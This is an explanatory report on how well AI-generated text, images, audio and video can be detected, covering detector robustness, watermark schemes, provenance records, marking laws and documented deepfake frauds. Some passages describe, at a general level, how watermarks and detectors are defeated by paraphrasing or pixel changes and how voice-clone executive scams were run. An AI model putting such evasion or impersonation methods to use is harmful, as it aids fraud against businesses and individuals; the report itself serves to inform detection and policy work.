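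Forgers can also alter images to evade detection. Miyachi and Uys tested BitMind's image detector on pictures with small pixel changes that researchers had designed to fool seven other detectors. The detector's AUC fell from 0.969 to 0.894 with the smallest changes and to 0.695 with the largest. Making such changes takes some technical knowledge, whereas anyone can reword a text with a subscription tool or a second chatbot. Text is therefore easier to disguise, although an honest user's text reaches a detector in better condition than an honest user's video.

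### Keeping detectors up to date

Detectors look for different evidence in each medium. The 2026 survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* lists word probabilities for text, irregular spatial frequencies for images and spectral cues for audio, and notes that no single framework covers them all. This matters because some kinds of evidence go out of date faster than others.

When developers change how an image or video generator works, the traces it leaves can change completely. The survey cites a detector trained on ProGAN images that scored 3.05% on images from diffusion models. This is presumably the share of fakes it caught, since guessing on equal numbers of real and fake images would give about 50% accuracy. New generators also appear quickly. All seven generators in DF26 came out within about nine months, and Alibaba released Wan 2.2 in July 2025 and Wan 2.6 that December.

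Language models change just as often, but their assistant style seems to carry over from one release to the next. New models can still make text detectors less accurate. In *DetectZoo*, GPT-4o and Qwen2-7B were consistently the hardest to detect and Llama 3 the easiest, and the survey reports trained text classifiers falling below 60% on unfamiliar models. But general-purpose language models can also recognise AI prose without being retrained for the purpose, and they have become much better at it as they have improved generally. So far, the same approach has worked less well for video.

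Recent training material is also scarcer for some media. The datasets available through *DetectZoo* contain roughly 12 million texts, 10 million of them from one collection, and 5.7 million images, but fewer than 400,000 audio clips. *DetectZoo* doesn't support video. Much of this material is old, and two of the four audio sets date from 2019. According to Chandra and colleagues, the newest published sets of real-world fakes before the 2024 collection dated from 2022 for audio and 2023 for video. They knew of none for images.

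Developers can generate their own fakes, but the cost depends on the medium. At commercial prices in autumn 2026, a million pages of text would cost between $800 and $34,000, and a million five-second speech clips between about $1,100 and $6,700. A million images would cost $34,000 to $134,000. A million five-second videos would cost at least $500,000, and a careful developer would want to use many generators and would have to repeat the exercise as new ones appeared. Free models are cheaper to run, but they don't provide examples of what commercial generators produce.

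Retraining helped audio detectors far more than image detectors in the 2024 test, but this may be due to the size of the training sets rather than images being harder to learn from. Sixty per cent of the images came to fewer than 1,200 examples, while the same share of the audio supplied around 30,000 because the researchers had cut it into four-second segments.

### How soon somebody needs a verdict

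A teacher can wait a day for a result, run two detectors, and ask the student for earlier drafts. A newsroom may have an hour. A bank employee on the phone has to decide while the caller is still talking, and someone in a video meeting may have to decide from a few seconds of video.

When detection is urgent, the detector has less material to work with, which limits accuracy by Chakraborty and colleagues' argument. Urgency also rules out slow methods. A large language model can spend time reasoning about a document and quoting suspicious passages, but a phone call needs a result before the caller hangs up.

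But the deadline depends on the situation as much as on the medium. A moderator may have to judge a text message at once, while a court can spend months on a recording. Speech and video seem harder to judge partly because people worry most about live calls, which leave little time to decide. A slower process, such as ringing the caller back, removes much of that disadvantage.

### Is the medium really the cause?

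The rival explanation is that most of the apparent differences between media come from how old a detector's training is and how much the material has been altered. The sizes of the effects favour this explanation, because retraining has changed scores by more than the gap between video and audio in the 2024 test. The best commercial scores for those two media differed by 0.14, while retraining one free audio detector, AASIST, raised its AUC by 0.48, from 0.43 to 0.91. Retraining a video detector with HunyuanVideo's clips raised its AUC on Grok Imagine from 0.665 to 0.968. Training on suitable examples raised the accuracy of the best detector of scientific figures from 53.7% to 95.6%.

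Scores also vary widely for the same detector and medium. BitMind's image model has an AUC of 0.9999 on GenImage but 0.674 on frames from DFDC, an older collection of face swaps. *Teffic-Audio* ranges from 93.0% accuracy on its worst test set to more than 99.9% on its best. Difficulty also varied within the 2024 test, whose videos included partly altered scenes that detectors handled badly. If its images included fewer partial alterations, some of the gap between 0.90 and 0.79 reflects the amount of alteration rather than the medium.

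Under the rival explanation, the medium still matters indirectly. It may have little effect once the age of a detector's training and the amount of evidence left are held equal, but it influences both. Updating a video detector costs far more than updating a text detector, so the available video detectors are likely to be more out of date. Reposting degrades a video but not a text. Face swaps and lip-syncs combine real and synthetic material by design, whereas a chatbot often writes a whole document.

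The current ranking therefore reflects the products and habits of 2026 more than the nature of text, sound and pictures. A company could close much of the gap by paying for a large, frequently updated set of compressed video. Text detection could fall behind just as quickly if a leading lab trained its assistant to write less like an assistant, or if word processors routinely included tools for disguising AI text.

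## In which media do watermarks and provenance records help?

Watermarks help most with images, because a good one survives nearly all ordinary editing. They are less reliable in text, where short or predictable passages can't hold much of a signal and rewording destroys it. Companies mark audio and video too, but there is less evidence on how well those marks survive. In every medium, a mark identifies only the output of generators that add one, so a missing mark doesn't show that something is genuine.

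Developers add watermarks on purpose, unlike the traces that passive detectors look for, so watermarks needn't fade as generators become more realistic.

### Hiding a signal in words

A language model often has several acceptable next tokens, and a text watermark hides a pattern in those choices. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a green-list scheme in 2023. It uses a secret key and the preceding token to select a random-looking part of the vocabulary, called the green list. The model slightly raises the score of every green token before picking the next token. The list changes at each step, so the model doesn't overuse any particular word.

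*Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) tests a watermark that adds 1.5 to each green token's score, which makes it about 4.5 times as likely relative to non-green tokens. If "grey" and "overcast" would each come up half the time without the watermark, and only "grey" is green, the model picks "grey" 82% of the time with it.

Someone with the key can rebuild the list at each step and count the green tokens. If a text of *T* tokens contains *G* green ones, and each list covers a share *γ* of the vocabulary, the test statistic is

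*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*γ*(1 − *γ*)*T*)

The *z*-score is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, measured in standard deviations. Suppose each green list covers half the vocabulary and 12 of the 16 tokens in a sentence are green. Chance would give 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, so *z* is 2. About 4% of unmarked sentences would score at least that high, which is too many to justify accusing anyone. If 48 of the 64 tokens in a longer passage are green, the proportion is the same but *z* is 4. Only about one in 26,000 unmarked passages would reach that score.

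Predictable wording weakens the signal. If the model had only one sensible choice for half of those 64 tokens, about 16 of that half would be green by chance. With 24 green tokens in the other half, the total is 40 and *z* falls back to 2.

Google's SynthID-Text, a version of which Anthropic uses in Claude, doesn't favour any words overall. A generator normally uses a random number to choose each word, but SynthID-Text computes that number from a key and the preceding words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. The moves are as random as before, but anyone who knows pi can recognise the sequence afterwards. SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens, scores each one using the key, and runs a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins each match. The detector recomputes the scores and averages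 them.

If a watermark's key fully determines each word choice, repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike. OpenAI's textGrain limits this loss of variety by leaving each choice partly to chance. The China Science Daily report *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) gives a simplified example in which two words start out equally likely. Half of all keys change their probabilities to 70% and 30%, and the other half change them to 30% and 70%.

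Text has far less room for a hidden signal than an image. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has more than 786,000 colour values, and a watermark can change most of them by amounts too small to see. A 500-word page has around 670 tokens, and changing any of them produces a different word. Sometimes only one word fits. In Anthropic's example, the word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" has to be "Mathematica".

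### How well text watermarks work

Outsiders can't properly test the watermarks in Claude or Gemini, because the companies keep the keys and don't publish their settings. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) therefore ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open models. OpenAI and the French company Mistral have published results for their own watermarks. Rijo (2026) summarises OpenAI's results in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, and Mistral summarises its own in *Keyrings and TextOrca*.

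| Watermark | Passage | False positive rate | Marked passages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text (Nemecek and colleagues) | Prose, 200 tokens | 1% | 39% |
| SynthID-Text (Nemecek and colleagues) | Prose, 400 tokens | 1% | 56% to 59% |
| textGrain (OpenAI, from Rijo) | Psychology, 200 tokens | 1% | about 80% |
| textGrain (OpenAI, from Rijo) | Psychology, 400 tokens | 1% | about 95% |
| Keyrings (Mistral) | Model output, 256 tokens | 0.1% | 91% to 95% |

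Only the SynthID-Text results are independent. They may understate what Google and Anthropic achieve, because the researchers used a simple score-averaging detector rather than a trained one. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat every other method it tried, including SynthID-Text. Mistral, writing two months later, says Keyrings beats both. Each company chose its own test, so it is unclear how the three methods rank.

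Nemecek and colleagues found that watermark detection on code was barely better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.55 and 0.57. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, because the model had so few real choices to make.

These rates look modest beside Pangram's 97% on fully AI-generated text. Although the documents in that test were longer, a watermark seems to add little to detection for unedited English prose. It is more useful for showing whose model was involved. It also doesn't penalise people who write plainly, because the test depends on a key and not on style. The threshold still needs checking, since *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports a 5.4% false positive rate for SynthID's text watermark.

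Editing makes text watermarks harder to detect. 樊 reports that in OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, the detector found 92% of watermarked texts before any changes, 66% after synonyms replaced a tenth of the words, and 17% after they replaced a quarter. Paraphrasing does even more damage, and in the forensic study it removed SynthID's mark from 58 of the 59 passages in which the detector had first found it. Translating the text with a tool that doesn't add a watermark also removes the signal.

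A watermark shows that a model chose many of the words in a text, but a person may still have written the original. If someone asks Claude to translate an article they wrote, Claude picks every word of the translation, so the whole text is marked. If they only ask it to correct the grammar, only the corrections can carry the mark, and there may be too few of them for it to be detected. A watermark is therefore probably less likely than Pangram to get an honest writer into trouble for light proofreading.

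### Pictures, sound and video

SynthID's image version uses one neural network to add a faint pattern across the pixels of a finished picture and another to find it. It works with any generator, and the pattern can also carry a short hidden message, such as which model made the picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a version that Google offers to partners. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.7% of marked images on average after everyday edits at their harshest settings. After several edits combined, it found 98.1%, compared with 4% to 56% for rival watermarks.

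Google ran this test on its own product, and journalists have found images that detectors miss. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) found that the SynthID detector missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google-generated image. The EBU also cites a July 2026 Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector failed to recognise some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that heavy cropping may remove the signal.

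Other image watermarks are added earlier in the process. Tree-Ring, for example, hides a pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model builds the picture, and its detector runs the process backwards to recover the noise. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) tested eight watermarks on pictures that AI editing tools had altered, at a false positive rate of about 1%. With no further changes to the pictures, detectors found seven of the marks at least 98.6% of the time, but found Tree-Ring only 63% to 80% of the time. Since most marks survive AI editing, a picture that has been through two companies' tools could carry marks from both.

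An audio watermark is a quiet signal spread over many frequencies and moments, shaped so that louder sounds cover it. SynthID turns the sound into a spectrogram, adds the mark there and converts the result back. Synthesisers that predict audio tokens can also be watermarked by steering the choice of tokens, as in text, but the detector has to turn the sound back into tokens and may not recover the same ones. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) tested this method with the CosyVoice3 synthesiser. A basic version of the watermark gave a *p*-value of 0.034, too weak to count as a detection at a 1% false positive rate, while the paper's own version gave about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

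Independent tests of audio watermarks are less encouraging than Google's results for images. In 2025, Yizhu Wen and colleagues tested nine audio watermarks against 22 types of alteration, and none survived all of them. The same year, Yigitcan Özer and colleagues found that neural codecs were the hardest alteration to survive, even for watermarks trained to withstand them.

A video watermark can treat each frame as a still image or spread the signal over several frames. The detector can then combine many weak readings, but each repost compresses the clip again, which can weaken the signal. The survival rates that Gowal and colleagues report come from still images, so they don't show how well SynthID's watermark survives in a video that has been reposted many times. Zhengyuan Jiang and colleagues tested four other video watermarks in a 2025 benchmark called VideoMarkBench and reported significant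 weaknesses.

All of this concerns ordinary handling, but somebody who wants to remove a watermark can reword a text or have another model redraw a picture. Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof that an attacker who can generate variations and judge their quality can remove any watermark that doesn't harm quality. Someone could also discredit a genuine photograph by forging a watermark on it. Companies have a reason to restrict access to their detectors, since attackers with unlimited access could adjust a file until the watermark was no longer detected.

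### Signed records

A provenance record is stored in a file's metadata, alongside the content. Many companies follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose records are called Content Credentials. When a camera, generator or editing program that follows the standard saves a file, it records what it did, computes a digital fingerprint of the content and signs the record with a private key. A checking tool verifies the signature and computes the fingerprint again. If somebody has changed the content without updating the record, the two fingerprints won't match.

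A valid provenance record proves that the holder of the signing key signed this statement about this file, but not that the statement is true. For example, a camera could correctly sign a photograph of a screen showing a generated image. Unlike AI watermarks, though, provenance records can help show that material is genuine, for example by documenting a news photograph's unbroken history from the camera onwards.

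Provenance records stored as metadata are easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, format changes and screenshots among the causes. Once a platform strips the record, the file looks the same as one that never had it. Text is the worst case because people copy words out of a file without its metadata, although a text watermark is copied along with the words.

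A missing record is only weak evidence that an image is not AI-generated. Suppose a tenth of the images on a website are synthetic, and 30% of those still have a record that identifies them as AI-generated. The absence of such a record then lowers the probability that an image is synthetic only from 10% to about 7%.

OpenAI adds both a signed record and a SynthID watermark to its images, so that a screenshot, which loses the record, still carries the watermark. A watermark can also contain a reference number for a copy of the record in a database, which lets a checker look it up after a platform has removed the original from the file.

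### Searching a developer's stored outputs

A company can also keep a copy of everything its model produces and search the copies for a match, which requires no change to the output. Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues tested this on text in 2023 with a database of 15 million generated passages. Their search compared meaning as well as wording, and it identified 80% to 97% of paraphrased passages while wrongly matching 1% of human-written ones. This is an advantage over most watermarks, which paraphrasing defeats.

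The equivalent for pictures is a reverse image search, which Gowal and colleagues mention as a complement to watermarks. In any medium, only the developer can run the search, and only on its own output. The developer would also have to store private conversations that many customers want deleted. As the database grows, chance matches become more likely, especially for short texts that many people could have written.

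### Who adds marks, and who can read them

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* found in July 2025 that only one of seven leading developers, Google, had a working text watermark. Text watermarks have since become much more common. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company now marks text from 19 Claude models worldwide, although six of the older ones may not do so reliably if a user changes certain settings. In October 2026, OpenAI began adding the textGrain watermark to ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the EU. Business customers using its API have to turn the watermark on themselves, and ChatGPT text outside the EU has none by default.

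Watermarking started earlier for images, video and audio than for text. By May 2026 Google had put its SynthID watermark on more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, PPC Land reports. People had used the checker in the Gemini app 50 million times, or about once for every 2,000 images and videos marked. OpenAI adopted SynthID for images that month and for audio in July.

The table shows which large companies let the public check for marks, based on the EBU review and the companies' own pages.

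| Medium | Public checkers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Text | None from OpenAI or Anthropic | Approved organisations can apply for access |
| Images | Google, OpenAI, Meta, TikTok | Meta's missed some cropped images |
| Audio | Google, OpenAI, Meta | OpenAI has used SynthID on audio only since July 2026 |
| Video | Google, Meta, TikTok | OpenAI's checker doesn't accept video |

Each tool mainly recognises its own company's marks, so a journalist with an unfamiliar picture may have to try four tools. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a partial remedy, the SynthID Detector, which also detects marks from OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. The detector covers images, audio and video, and Google is opening it to everyone. Text has no shared checker, and although Google and Anthropic use the same basic method, they have different keys.

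The larger gap is that some generators never add a mark. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can skip watermarking, and The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that many image tools have little incentive to adopt these standards. T. J. Thomson, a digital media researcher who spoke to Information Age, expects people who want to hide their use of AI to edit the text or choose a model without a watermark.

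More durable watermarks can't make up for generators that don't add them. On the website where a tenth of the images are synthetic, suppose half of the synthetic images come from generators that add marks. Even if 99.7% of those marks survive, about 5% of the unmarked images will be synthetic. If 90% of the synthetic images came from such generators but only 80% of the marks survived, the figure would drop to 3%.

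### What the law requires

China, the EU and California all have marking duties in force, and California's leaves out text.

| Place | In force since | Media covered |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1 September 2025 | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes |
| EU | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | Text, images, audio and video |
| California | 2 August 2026 | Images, audio and video |

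China's labelling measures require visible or audible labels in many cases and a hidden label in the file's metadata. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms must check uploads for the metadata and tell users when content is, or may be, AI-generated.

In the EU, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing. Systems already on the market before 2 August had a grace period until 2 December, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). On 10 June, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code on how to comply, and around 190 organisations have signed it. The Commission's guidelines followed on 20 July, according to DLA Piper (2026).

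EU law separately requires whoever publishes the material to visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the provider's invisible mark doesn't satisfy this duty for deepfakes.

California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in their output and offer a free public tool that detects it. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must show users any provenance data they find and may not knowingly remove it. Separate requirements for camera makers take effect a year later.

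The EU and California both try to apply their disclosure rules to open models. The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover Article 50. In California, from January 2027, websites that offer model weights for download may not knowingly host a generator that lacks the required disclosures. Neither rule stops someone from downloading a compliant model and switching the mark off.

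## Which media have been used in documented frauds?

Fraudsters have used all four media. Most of the largest impersonation cases combined written messages with a cloned voice. Fraudsters have also used generated images in false expense claims and generated music in royalty fraud. Victims and banks usually discovered the impersonations by checking a payment or testing the caller's story rather than by running a detector. Neither the FBI nor Singapore's police breaks down losses by medium, so the losses from each can't be worked out from official totals.

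### Eight cases

| Case | Loss | Media | What exposed or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British energy company, 2019 | €220,000 | Voice | The caller asked for a second payment |
| Arup, Hong Kong, 2024 | About $25 million | Message, then video call | The employee checked with head office |
| Ferrari, Italy, 2024 | None | Messages, then voice | An executive asked a check question |
| Companies in several countries, 2024 to 2026 | $129 million (alleged) | Voice and video | Unclear |
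| Fideuram, Italy, 2026 | €95 million, more than half recovered | Message, voice and emails | The bank's internal controls |
| Expense claims, 2025 | Unknown | Images of receipts | Expense-checking software |
| Phishing campaign, 2025 | None reported | Text, including code | Microsoft's email filter |
| Music streaming, United States, 2017 to 2024 | Over $10 million (alleged) | Music | A royalty agency stopped paying |

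As far as public accounts show, software that looks for synthetic voices or faces played no part in the five impersonation cases.

In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy company took a call from someone who sounded like the head of its German parent company, and sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary. The executive became suspicious when the caller rang again, from an Austrian number, to ask for more. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, told the Wall Street Journal that the fraudsters had used AI to imitate the voice. The insurer did not publish a recording or a forensic analysis, so the caller could have been a human mimic.

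The Arup fraud began with a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the engineering company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee who received it in Hong Kong suspected phishing, but a video call with several familiar colleagues, all of them fake, removed those doubts. The employee then made 15 transfers before checking with head office.

A Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages and then a call from someone imitating the chief executive's voice and southern Italian accent. According to Bloomberg, the executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

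The largest alleged scheme used fake audio or video of chief executives. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced charges in November against three men arrested in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September. ("Super intelligence" is the department's term for AI.) Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026), which gives the sum in Australian dollars, describes the method that prosecutors allege. A fake chief executive would tell an employee about a confidential deal. The employee would then contact lawyers at an international firm who were supposedly handling it, but the accused impersonated them too. One of the accused kept a script for the lawyer's call, with wording meant to stop victims from discussing the deal with colleagues. The victims included a hospital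 system in Missouri, which lost $4.8 million, and a British financial technology company, which lost $11.6 million.

Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, lost money to much the same method in February 2026. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment. Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a foreign transaction. Someone with the voice of a senior lawyer then rang to confirm it. il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) adds that the chairman knew the lawyer and recognised the voice, and that emails imitating the law firm's supplied the account details. The finance director made the transfers on the chairman's instructions.

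Fideuram's internal controls then raised the alarm. A Chinese bank blocked and returned more than €40 million, and Italian and Portuguese authorities seized another €13 million in Portugal. At least €36 million is still missing after the fraudsters converted it into cryptocurrency.

### Receipts, phishing and royalties

Forged receipts are harder to document case by case, because each fraud is small and companies rarely publicise them. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported figures from AppZen, which sells expense-checking software. AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents AppZen found that September, compared with none a year earlier. This is one of the few kinds of fraud where software regularly detects the fakes, partly by reading a file's metadata, which a screenshot removes. The 14% includes only the forgeries AppZen recognised, so it would miss careful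 ones.

AI authorship is hard to prove for text. In August 2025 Microsoft blocked a phishing campaign whose attachment hid malicious code among business terms. Microsoft's own AI tool classified the code as probably written by a language model, because it was wordier and more elaborate than a person would have made it. The email filter stopped the messages because of clues unrelated to AI authorship, such as a sender's address that matched the recipient's and a link to a suspicious site.

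Music fraud works differently because it doesn't require deceiving a listener. Streaming services divide royalties by each track's play count, so a fraudster can upload thousands of songs and have bots play them. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged a North Carolina musician with collecting more than $10 million this way from hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. Spreading the plays over so many songs kept any one track from standing out. The agency that collects songwriting royalties from American streaming services had stopped paying the musician in 2023.

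Deezer reports that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. To get that figure, the company has to detect both that a track is AI-generated and that bots are streaming it. Detecting the bots matters more for identifying fraud, because they could just as well play songs recorded by people.

### How anyone knows that AI was involved

The evidence of AI use in most of these cases is weak. The claim came from an insurer in the 2019 case and from unnamed sources in the Fideuram case. Victims seldom record telephone calls, so investigators often have nothing to run through a detector. Prosecutors who seize suspects' computers can find the cloning software, which would be much better evidence, but no court has yet tested the American allegations.

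News reports also differ about the same case. According to Reuters, fraudsters used AI in 2025 to mimic an Italian minister and persuade the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million, which the authorities later recovered. il Giornale lists that case as one of the precedents for the Fideuram case but describes the cloned voice at Fideuram as a step beyond them. A tally of AI frauds could therefore include or omit the Moratti case depending on which report it relied on.

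Another of il Giornale's precedents shows that the method depends little on AI. The engineering group Maire Tecnimont lost about €18 million in 2018, after people posing as the group's chief executive and a Swiss lawyer held conference calls with the head of its Indian business about a secret acquisition in China. The fraudsters told the same story as at Fideuram, used the same kind of supporting lawyer, and apparently spoke in ordinary human voices. Voice cloning probably makes such calls more convincing to someone who knows the person being impersonated well, as Fideuram's chairman did, but it is hard to say how many of the newer frauds would have failed without it.

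### The official totals

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime from the American public, first included a section on AI in its report for 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints with AI-related information, 2.2% of all complaints, and losses of $893 million, 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total.

| Type of crime | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
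|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632.0 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $19.5 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $12.6 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | $7.1 million | $798 million | 0.9% |

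(The crime types in the FBI's breakdown add up to about $799 million, so roughly $95 million of the AI-related losses have no type.)

The rows list types of fraud rather than media. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, can involve an AI-written email, a cloned voice or both. In investment fraud, according to the FBI, criminals use chatbots to hold thousands of conversations at once, and investment clubs use generated videos and voices of celebrities and business leaders. The $632 million in AI-related investment fraud losses could therefore come mostly from text, mostly from video or equally from both. The figure for "distress" scams, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, comes closest to covering a single medium. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams, less than a hundredth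 of the AI-related losses from investment fraud.

The AI label depends largely on what victims noticed and chose to report. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a news article about the report, calls the $893 million a minimum, and many victims never report the fraud. AARP, an American organisation for older people, makes the same point about fraud in general. The label can also overstate AI's role. A victim may blame AI for a call that a human mimic made, and the whole loss counts as AI-related even if the fraudster used AI only for a profile picture.

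The FBI compares the AI-related investment losses with the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud overall, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't show it, because the same gap would appear if most investment fraudsters had used no AI.

A few large cases can also dominate the totals. Arup's $25 million loss equals more than four fifths of the losses the FBI recorded in a year for AI-related business email compromise. Fideuram's loss, about $108 million before recoveries, is more than three times that total. Year-to-year changes are weak evidence of a trend when one successful call can shift the total this much.

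In Singapore, by contrast, scam losses are falling. Xinhua's *Singapore scam, cybercrime cases fall 17.9 pct in H1* (2026) gives the police figures for the first half of 2026. Scam cases fell by 14.4% from the same period a year earlier, to 16,821, and losses fell by 17.9% to S$410.6 million (about $323 million). These figures don't separate out scams that used AI either. But losses fell while voice and video generators improved a great deal, which is evidence against the idea that fraud losses simply rise with the quality of generators. The fall doesn't prove that AI is harmless, because better police work or bank controls could have outweighed better fakes.

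Many scams do not require synthetic media. *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* (Chua, 2026) reports a surge in cases involving Pokémon trading cards in Singapore.

### Have researchers prepared for the wrong frauds?

*The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, May 2026), a position paper, compares the subjects of detection research with the harm that deepfakes have done. It covers 438 papers on deepfakes from 2017 to 2025, of which 389 address a particular threat. Of those 389, 276 (71.0%) concern face swaps and talking-head videos of public figures, and 111 (28.5%) concern audio. One deals with sexual images that people make of others they know, one with fakes that spread through messaging services, and none with live scam calls.

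Raza thinks this happens because researchers reuse earlier test sets. The 2019 collection FaceForensics++ established a standard task, and papers that use that task are easier to compare, review and publish. Data is scarcest for the uses that Raza thinks cause the most harm, because most recordings of scam calls belong to telephone companies and the police, and researchers can't share intimate images of real victims.

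The imbalance looks real, although Raza sorted the papers with keyword rules and did not check a sample by hand. The rules settled ties in favour of the rarest categories, which would make the imbalance look smaller. Raza estimates that the public-figure category would still hold about half the papers even if every doubtful classification had wrongly favoured it.

The description of that category is less exact. Raza puts ten of 13 widely used test collections in it, but lists only two of the ten as collections of public figures or celebrities. Three others contain actors, and three consist of still images. "Face manipulation" would be a more accurate name. Some of that research is relevant to fraud, because a face swap in a video meeting uses the same technology whether the face belongs to a president or a finance director.

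The count also stops at 2025. In 2026, Xue and colleagues published recordings of synthetic speech sent through call software, and Firc and colleagues published a test of live face swaps. These two studies don't correct the imbalance, but they do make the count of zero for live calls out of date.

The evidence on harm is weaker than the evidence on research. Raza cites the FBI's annual reports to say that fraud with synthetic media has caused losses "in the billions" and that complaints have grown more than tenfold. But the FBI's total for all AI-related crime in 2025 is $893 million. Its three-year tables for people aged 60 and over mark AI as not captured in 2023 and 2024, so the source of the growth figure is unclear. Raza also says that voice-clone calls are the fastest-growing category by financial loss, but the FBI doesn't publish a total for cloned voices.

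Raza points out that no deepfake video is known to have decided an election in 2024, and that journalists and ordinary users, not detectors, caught most of the political fakes. The closest thing to a counterexample was a fabricated audio recording of a Slovak politician in 2023. But fake videos of famous people have been used to advertise fraudulent investments, and investment fraud had by far the largest AI-related losses of any category in the FBI's report. A detector for videos of public figures could be quite useful against these advertisements if social media companies ran it on them.

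Raza's case is strongest on intimate imagery, which isn't fraud. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove images of child sexual abuse, assessed 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Better detection would help moderators find such material, but victims suffer even when everyone who sees the images knows they are fake.

Raza considers the objection that voice scams succeed through manipulation, so police work and public education matter more than detectors. Raza replies that scams with cloned voices were not this common before cheap voice tools existed. That is nearly true by definition, and Raza has no figures on whether more people now fall for impersonation than would have anyway. The paper gives good reason to test detectors on live telephone calls, but it doesn't establish that such detectors would reduce losses more than other measures would.

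### What the cases leave out

Large thefts by cloned voice are much more likely to be documented than small image frauds, even if the image frauds add up to more. The voice thefts come to light when money disappears from an account or a supposedly kidnapped relative comes home. Nothing similar exposes a forged receipt for a £40 dinner, or a fake photograph of a dented car if the insurer pays.

Text is probably the most undercounted medium. A victim can report that a voice sounded exactly like a friend's, but has little reason to wonder whether AI wrote an email. In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who received messages that an AI had researched and written, 54% clicked the link, the same rate as for messages by human experts. Someone fooled by either kind would have filed much the same complaint. A language model could also have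 written the WhatsApp message that began the Fideuram fraud, but a person can write a message like that in a minute, and the difference would hardly matter to the bank.

Journalists also prefer striking cases. A video meeting full of fake colleagues made headlines around the world, and writers on deepfakes still cite it, while business email compromise cost Americans $3 billion in 2025 and got far less attention. The eight cases in the table have the same bias. Five of them involve impersonation of executives or their associates, and that proportion reflects what companies, prosecutors and reporters make public as much as what fraudsters usually do.

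### Do fraudsters pick the medium that is hardest to detect?

The large impersonation frauds rely on voices and messages at least as much as on video, even though detectors do worst on video in most tests. Fraudsters therefore probably don't choose a medium because detectors do badly on it. Speech detectors can have low error rates on public test sets, but they can't stop a fraud if nobody runs them on the call.

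Cost and effort could also explain why fraudsters prefer voice. Synthetic speech is cheap, while a convincing group video call takes preparation. People also ordinarily discuss payments by telephone, so a fraudster doesn't need an excuse to call. The preference for voice is therefore only weak evidence about whether detection affects the choice of medium.

For impersonation, the better explanation is that fraudsters go where people act quickly on trust and no software is monitoring the conversation. The fraudsters claimed authority, invented a deadline and asked for secrecy, all of which made victims less likely to consult anyone. Chua reports that eight in ten scam victims in Singapore handed over the money themselves, so most scammers there didn't need to break into an account. The Arup employee and Fideuram's chairman each had a second channel that seemed to confirm the first, but the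 fraudsters controlled that one too.

That explanation doesn't account for fraud involving AI-generated music or fake expense claims, which people still attempt even though Deezer checks incoming tracks for AI and companies run software on expense claims. Each attempt costs almost nothing, and software often approves the payment, so a fraudster can fail often and keep trying. Automated checks probably also make these frauds more visible, because they produce counts, which telephone calls don't.

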